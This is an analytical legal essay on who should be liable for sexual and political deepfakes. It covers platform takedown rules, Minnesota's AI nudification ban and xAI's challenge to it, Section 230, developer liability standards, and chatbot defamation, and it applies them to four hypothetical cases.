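The European Union's Digital Services Act divides the risk more evenly. Platforms must give reasons for removing something, and all but the smallest must give the person who posted it six months to appeal for free. They must also suspend people who frequently send plainly unfounded notices. Suspension costs the platform little and doesn't depend on a satirist having the money to sue. Congress could add a similar suspension rule to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, along with a counter-notice process that doesn't require a notary, without delaying the initial removal.

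### The four cases

In case A, the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't apply because the recording isn't sexual, and the target probably has no copyright in it. The target can only report the clip under the platform's own rules and hope for a better response than the researchers got from X. The NO FAKES Act would help, and the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn cites the Pikesville recording as a reason to pass it. The notarised counter-notice suits this case well, since no impersonator would sign one. But the school system removed Eiswert within a day, and the fingerprint rule would have left the first night's copies up until somebody reported each one. The bill would also help an official caught on a genuine recording. The official could swear it was fake, and an anonymous whistle-blower would then have to stay silent or give a name. Requiring platforms to act on a court's finding that a recording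 is fake would avoid that danger and undo *Hassell*, but it would take longer.

The parodist in case B does best under present law, because Section 230 means the platform has no legal reason to remove the parody when the candidate objects. But if the parody reuses the campaign's own footage, the campaign can send a copyright notice. Under the NO FAKES Act, a notice sent two weeks before the vote would keep the parody offline until after it, even if the parodist had a response notarized the same day. A notice against the cropped copy might leave the labelled original online, but only if the platform removes exact matches alone. Platforms may choose looser matching to catch edited copies.

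The committee in case C has lawyers who can prepare a counter-notice in a day, but it would still face the same fourteen-day wait. An official could use that wait to remove an attack from every large platform in the last two weeks of a campaign without going to a judge. California's AB 2655 took a similar approach, and a court struck it down under Section 230. Section 230 would not block a federal statute, so opponents would have to rely on the First Amendment.

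Case D is the one the TAKE IT DOWN Act handles well. The girl, or a parent acting for her, can get a mainstream platform to remove the image within 48 hours without knowing who made it or whether anyone thinks it's real. If the classmate started from a selfie she took, she can also send a copyright notice. If the platform ignores her, she can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the Act. No removal duty covers copies on a classmate's phone, and the image can spread through a school in less than 48 hours.

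## Developers of AI tools and the people who use them

A platform can remove a fake only after somebody has posted it, whereas the company behind the software could have refused to produce it. American states have moved from punishing users towards restricting the tools, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. Minnesota went furthest in 2026, with penalties of up to $500,000 each time somebody uses a tool to make a fake nude of a real person. A federal appeals court has put that law on hold.

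### The argument for going upstream

The argument for holding developers liable assumes that people who make fakes are hard to find and often poor, that the companies that make the tools are few and can pay damages, and that these companies can prevent misuse cheaply because they decide what the software will do. If so, one judgment against a developer deters more than dozens of suits against its users.

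The law professor Reinier Kraakman gave the standard account of this strategy in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is a private party who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as a pharmacist does by refusing to fill a forged prescription. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability needed four conditions to work:

- Ordinary penalties fail to deter serious misconduct.
- Gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to prevent it.
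- They can prevent it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.
- Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Gideon Parchomovsky and co-authors (2026) approach the question through product design. American courts already hold manufacturers responsible for some foreseeable misuse of their products. Under the usual test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A voice-cloning service that accepts any recording without checking whose voice it is might be defective under this test.

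### Whether the premises hold

Good evidence supports the claim that users are hard to find. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites testimony that more than half of victims don't know who made the images. It also quotes figures from xAI, the Elon Musk company whose Grok software generates images. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent 70,000 reports to the national clearing house for child exploitation, and it counts 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 200 suspended accounts, though arrests lag behind reports and one person may hold several accounts.

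But the three women who testified for the Minnesota bill knew who had targeted them. He was a trusted friend who had made pornographic fakes of more than 80 women, in one case from a family photograph on a private Facebook account. He apparently hadn't published the images, so it wasn't clear that he had committed a crime. Legislators could close that gap without involving developers by making it an offence to create a sexual forgery, as the UK did.

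Developers vary widely in wealth. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in litigation over Grok and other claims. The people who run dedicated "nudify" sites seem closer in wealth to their users. San Francisco got only $100,000 from the operator it settled with, and liability does less to deter a small company that can't pay a judgment, just as it does with a teenager. There are also many developers, since James Strahler's phone alone held more than 24 AI platforms.

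How easily a developer can prevent impersonation depends on the tool. A voice-cloning service can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud before it copies the voice, and someone with only an old recording can't do this. Four of the six voice-cloning companies that Consumer Reports assessed in 2025 had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. A dedicated nudify site can close with almost no loss to the public. According to material submitted to Minnesota's legislature, such services advertise with slogans like "Undress Any Girl You Want", and fewer than half of the apps in one study asked about consent. Their owners have no reason to prevent misuse because their business depends on it.

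General-purpose image tools are much harder, because a filter misses some abuse and blocks some lawful requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send such a tool a million requests to edit photographs of people, and 1% are abusive. A filter that catches 95% of the abuse and wrongly blocks 3% of lawful requests lets through 500 abusive requests and blocks 29,700 lawful ones. A stricter filter that catches 99% of the abuse but wrongly blocks 15% of lawful requests lets through only 100 abusive requests but blocks 148,500 lawful ones.

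At a penalty of $500,000 an image, the stricter filter saves the company $200 million but blocks 118,800 more lawful edits. The company would prefer the looser filter only if each of those edits were worth more than about $1,700 to it, and most earn it pennies. A developer that faces the maximum penalty will therefore tighten the filter until the feature is nearly useless, or turn it off. That loss may be justified to stop fake nudes. If the same penalty applied to realistic pictures of politicians, satirists would lose the tool without any court deciding that they had done wrong.

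Open-weight models are the biggest weakness in the argument. Their developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it, change it and run it on their own computer, and nobody can switch off those copies. Precautions taken before release may not last. In 2022 Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users soon trained versions that could generate them. Developers can't reliably stop anyone who is willing to learn to run such a model.

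They may still stop many others. One of the women told Minnesota legislators that a 12-year-old could make a fake nude of a classmate "in the time it takes to walk between classes". A child acting on impulse uses whatever is on the phone, and a refusal, or having to spend an evening installing software, may be enough to stop them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that activity moved elsewhere when MrDeepfakes closed, but they studied people who already belonged to forums for fakes. Nobody has measured how many offenders are casual.

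Payment companies and hosting sites may be better gatekeepers than the developers of open models. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from its payment processor. A few payment companies handle most online purchases, and they have plenty of money. But they know much less than developers about what each user is making, so they tend to block whole subjects.

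### Strict liability in Minnesota

Legislators who want to make developers liable can choose how much a claimant must prove, which matters most to a careful company whose filter misses one image.

| Standard | What the claimant or the state must prove about the developer | Result for a careful general-purpose developer |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Its tool made the prohibited image | Liable for every image that gets through |
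| Negligent design | A reasonable safer design would have prevented the harm | Should win, but perhaps only after a long lawsuit |
| Knowledge of specific misuse | It knew about particular abuse and carried on | Not liable if it acts on reports |
| Tool "primarily designed" for unauthorised replicas | The tool exists mainly to copy people without permission | Not liable |
| User-only liability | Nothing, because only the user can be liable | Not liable |

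Minnesota chose strict liability in HF 1606, which took effect on 1 August 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* defines "nudifying" as altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original image of an identifiable person did not show, with a result so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to that person. Anyone who owns or controls a website, app or program must not let users nudify images with it or nudify images for them, and nobody may advertise a nudification service.

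The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. The law exempts tools, such as Photoshop used by hand, that require the user's own "technical skill", meaning substantial technological or artistic judgment in shaping the result. It is less clear whether the exemption covers open-weight models, because installing one may take expertise even if typing the prompt doesn't.

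Minnesota's AI nudification ban is much broader than its popular name suggests. Its definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh, so a tool that puts a clothed woman into a swimsuit may violate it. In MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), the First Amendment scholar Jeff Kosseff pointed out that a company is liable even if the person depicted consented, and even if the company tried to stop the use.

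### X.AI v. Ellison

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It relied on the First Amendment and calculated that 100,000 images could expose it to $50 billion in penalties. That figure assumes the maximum for every image, and a court could award far less. Fortune (2026) reported that xAI did not contest the state's interest in banning the distribution of fake nudes without consent, but said the law "extends far beyond that goal".

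Judge Donovan Frank, in his *Order* (2026) of 31 July, declined to block the law before it took effect the next day. xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the bill, and Frank thought the delay suggested that the harm was not immediate. The US Justice Department filed a statement on 18 August, the day before Frank heard argument. Constantin (2026) reports in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department took no side on the injunction but argued that the law reaches further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

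xAI argued that the law covered images with no nudity in them and made no exception for political, artistic, medical or journalistic work. Its examples included a male politician redrawn as a shirtless strongman. It objected that consenting adults could not use the tool on their own pictures, and that strict liability would deter companies that forbid nudification and enforce the ban. Existing laws against distributing such images, it said, would burden less speech.

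The state answered that Grok's image generator is a tool, not speech by xAI. It argued that any speech belongs to the users, and that xAI can't represent them in court because it bans what they want to do. The state compared nudification software to lock picks and noted that xAI had admitted it could disable the feature selectively. It also argued that laws against users don't stop the harm at its source. Those laws work only if someone sees the image and the offender is identifiable and within the state's reach, and by then the injury has happened.

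The state also cited *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), a file-sharing case in which the Supreme Court recognised that suing every infringer may be impossible. The ruling was narrower than the state's use of it. Grokster could be liable because it had promoted its software as a way to infringe copyright, while HF 1606 applies even to a company that does everything it can to prevent misuse.

The state contradicted itself on satire. It said the law "fully exempts" parody because no reasonable person takes parody as fact. But it also defended applying the law to the picture of the shirtless politician by saying that a satirist could make it in Photoshop, which would be unnecessary if the picture were exempt. The definition depends on whether the body looks real, not on whether viewers believe the event happened. The claim that the law regulates only a tool is also weak because nobody can tell whether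 Grok has broken the law without looking at the picture it made, which is close to the definition of a content-based rule.

Frank again refused an injunction on 4 September. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he relied mainly on the delay and did not discuss who was likely to win. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), quotes his finding that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". MPR News (2026) reported that he called the constitutional issues complex and left them for later.

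By then xAI had already altered Grok in Minnesota. eWeek's *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* reported that the changes came after the law took effect and that the judge took them into account. So the law changed a large company's behaviour within weeks, before anybody had paid a penalty. Enforcement against xAI was a realistic threat because a state investigator can test a public tool without finding a victim or user, and the company could pay. It is unknown how many lawful edits the changes prevented Minnesotans from making.

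xAI appealed the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit granted it an injunction, as Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). In February the same court had refused to suspend Minnesota's election deepfake law for a legislator who waited sixteen months to ask. The judges may have thought three months more excusable, or xAI's case stronger, but the order leaves observers to guess. xAI had asked Frank to bar enforcement against itself, so other companies may not be able to rely on the order. It also may not stop victims from suing, since the attorney general is the only defendant. No ruling on the appeal had followed by early December.

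### What a company has to know

The Supreme Court considered a similar law in *Smith v. California* (1959). Los Angeles made it a crime for a bookseller to keep an obscene book for sale, even if he did not know what was in it, and a judge sentenced Eleazar Smith to 30 days in jail. The Court reversed the conviction even though obscenity has no constitutional protection. It reasoned that a bookseller who is liable regardless of knowledge will sell only books he has inspected, so the public will lose lawful books along with obscene ones. The Court did not say exactly how much a bookseller must know.

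Fake nudes may well be punishable, as obscene books are. But a company that fears a penalty for every mistake will also refuse lawful pictures, as the filter example shows, and this is a problem for Minnesota. Although *Smith* was a criminal case, *New York Times v. Sullivan* applied similar reasoning to civil damages, and a $500,000 penalty would frighten more companies than a month in jail.

A better reply is that software can inspect every image before the user sees it, while no bookseller can read every book. A classifier can usually recognise nudity, but it cannot tell from an image whether the person shown consented. Minnesota avoids this problem by making consent irrelevant, which makes the law broader. Requiring documented consent would protect more lawful images, but the company would have to run a verification system.

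Minnesota told Frank that xAI can't play "the proverbial ostrich" because the company's own reports show that it knows about the abuse. If so, the state could win without strict liability, under a less drastic rule that requires proof of knowledge or recklessness. That rule would make a company liable if it learned of a weakness and left it open, but not if its tested safeguards failed unexpectedly. Kosseff (2026) writes in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind makes AI companies liable.

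Sexual images of real children are a partial exception, because there is no constitutional right to make them and over-blocking therefore does less harm to speech. Even for these images, the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) that criminal liability requires some knowledge by the defendant.

### The suits over Grok's images

Victims have also sued xAI directly. The state's filings cite an estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images, including 23,000 that appeared to show children, in the 11 days after X launched a new editing feature. "Sexualised" is a wider category than "nude".

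One early plaintiff is a woman suing xAI, the maker of Grok, as Jane Doe. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports that an X user used Grok to turn a photograph of her into a revealing bikini picture, then posted it. The picture stayed up for three days, and she missed work trying to get it removed. She wants to represent everyone in the country whom Grok depicted in a sexualised image without consent. Her claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance and unfair competition.

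Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, and xAI responded by suing her in Texas, where it says its terms of service require disputes to be heard. In later cases listed in the state's brief, five children brought a class action in California, and two Arkansas families sued over images of daughters under 15. A British Labour MP also sued after Grok users made images of her "being chlorophormed [sic] and prepared for sexual assault", as the brief quotes her claim. No court appears to have decided yet whether xAI is liable in any of these cases.

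Negligent design suits the facts better than strict liability. If xAI could switch off this kind of editing, as Minnesota says the company admitted, a claimant can point to a safer alternative. But courts usually confine product liability to physical injury and property damage, and Jane Doe's distress and missed work are neither. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies, but that case concerned a boy's death. Many states also limit recovery for purely emotional harm in ordinary negligence claims. A short statute that recognised the injury would help victims more than another theory of product defect.

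### Whether Section 230 protects what a model generates

Section 230 immunity covers only information that someone else provided, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as a provider of it. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a housing site had no immunity for questions it wrote that led users to state unlawful preferences, because the site had helped develop what made the content illegal.

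The user of an image generator supplies the photograph and the instruction, but the software creates the naked body, which is what makes the image unlawful. xAI could argue that the software only carries out the user's wishes, as a word processor does, but a word processor doesn't invent a body. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, have both said that it does not cover generative AI, although a court may give little weight to what legislators say decades later. xAI's claim to Section 230 immunity is weaker still when Grok posts the picture from its own account.

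Claims about a product's design may avoid the question. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive fast. The parents blamed the product and did not need to rely on anything a user had posted. X would still have Section 230 immunity for hosting a fake that a user made with somebody else's tool. HF 1606 does not change that immunity.

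### More lenient standards

Under a knowledge standard, a developer becomes responsible when it learns of particular abuse and does nothing, but general awareness is not enough. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack simply by knowing that the group responsible used their services. In 2025, California applied a version of this standard to companies that supply services to deepfake pornography sites. If a supplier continues its service for 30 days after a prosecutor or victim sends it proper evidence, the law presumes that it knew. The rule gives an innocent supplier time to check, but a victim must first find the tool, and by then the abuse has already happened at least once.

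The NO FAKES Act would target tools "primarily designed" to produce unauthorised digital replicas. Copyright law uses the same phrase for devices that break copy protection, so courts have experience with it. The rule would cover a site offering ready-made clones of pop stars, but not a general image editor or an honest voice-cloning service. Developers could try to get around it by adding a few harmless features and calling the product a photo editor. Copyright law addresses this problem by also covering devices marketed for the forbidden purpose, and a slogan about undressing girls would clearly meet that test.

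This seems the best rule for nudify apps, because over-blocking hardly matters when a tool has almost no lawful use. The British government took a similar view in December 2025, when it announced a ban on nudification tools. Such a rule would do little about Grok, however, because most requests to Grok are lawful.

If only users are liable, developers have no legal reason to filter anything, though some will to protect their reputations. Reuters reported that xAI has begun suing users who xAI says evaded Grok's safeguards to make sexual images of people without consent. These suits may help because xAI can match an account to its records more easily than a victim can. But the company chooses whom to sue, and neither it nor anyone else can collect damages from a user with no money.

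### Chatbots that invent facts

Defamation claims over chatbot answers raise a different problem, because the user may not have asked for a falsehood. In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it wrongly said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025.

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* found that no reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had displayed warnings about possible errors, and Riehl soon established that the accusation was false. The judge also rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes is negligent in itself, which would amount to strict liability. Walters, a public figure, could not show actual malice or any damage.

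Little of this reasoning would protect a company that makes voice clones. The person who orders a clone knows the words are false, and listeners hear the finished file without seeing the warnings on the company's website. The ruling is more useful for judging fault, because it treats a company's work to reduce errors as evidence of care, as a negligent-design standard would.

### The four cases

In case A, HF 1606 doesn't apply because the fake is a recording. A negligence rule could work if the cloning service never checked for consent, since a check would cost the service little and would have stopped a colleague with an old recording. The target would first have to find out which service was used. In Pikesville, the police needed nine months to unlock the phone that identified it.

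A record-keeping duty might therefore help more than damages would. California requires large AI providers to embed hidden data in images, video and audio that identifies the provider and the particular output. The police could use this mark to subpoena the right company on the first day. Innocent users would lose very little, though an offender may destroy the mark by editing the file. Services should release a user's name only after the review that *Dendrite* or *Cahill* requires.

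The parodist in case B is the most likely to be harmed by developer liability and the least likely to know that a law caused the harm. A company that fears suits from candidates will refuse to clone any politician, and the parodist will see only an error message. No court will review that refusal, and the parodist can't reverse it with an anti-SLAPP motion. The "primarily designed" standard would leave general-purpose tools available to the parodist, and someone with the skill to run an open-weight model could use that instead.

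Developer liability is unnecessary in Case C because the official can directly sue the committee, which is identifiable and has money. Holding the toolmaker liable would mainly lead AI companies to decide which political images campaigns may make, and a committee could still hire someone to alter a photograph by hand.

In case D, the obvious defendant is the app's operator. The girl doesn't need to prove which classmate used the app, and Minnesota's law, if it survives, would let her recover up to triple damages and her legal fees. But she does need to know which app made the image, and the operator may be abroad or have no money, so removing the app from app stores may protect her classmates better than a judgment would. If the classmate used a mainstream tool instead, a rule that penalized its maker only for weaknesses it knew about and didn't fix would give the maker a strong reason to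 fix them.
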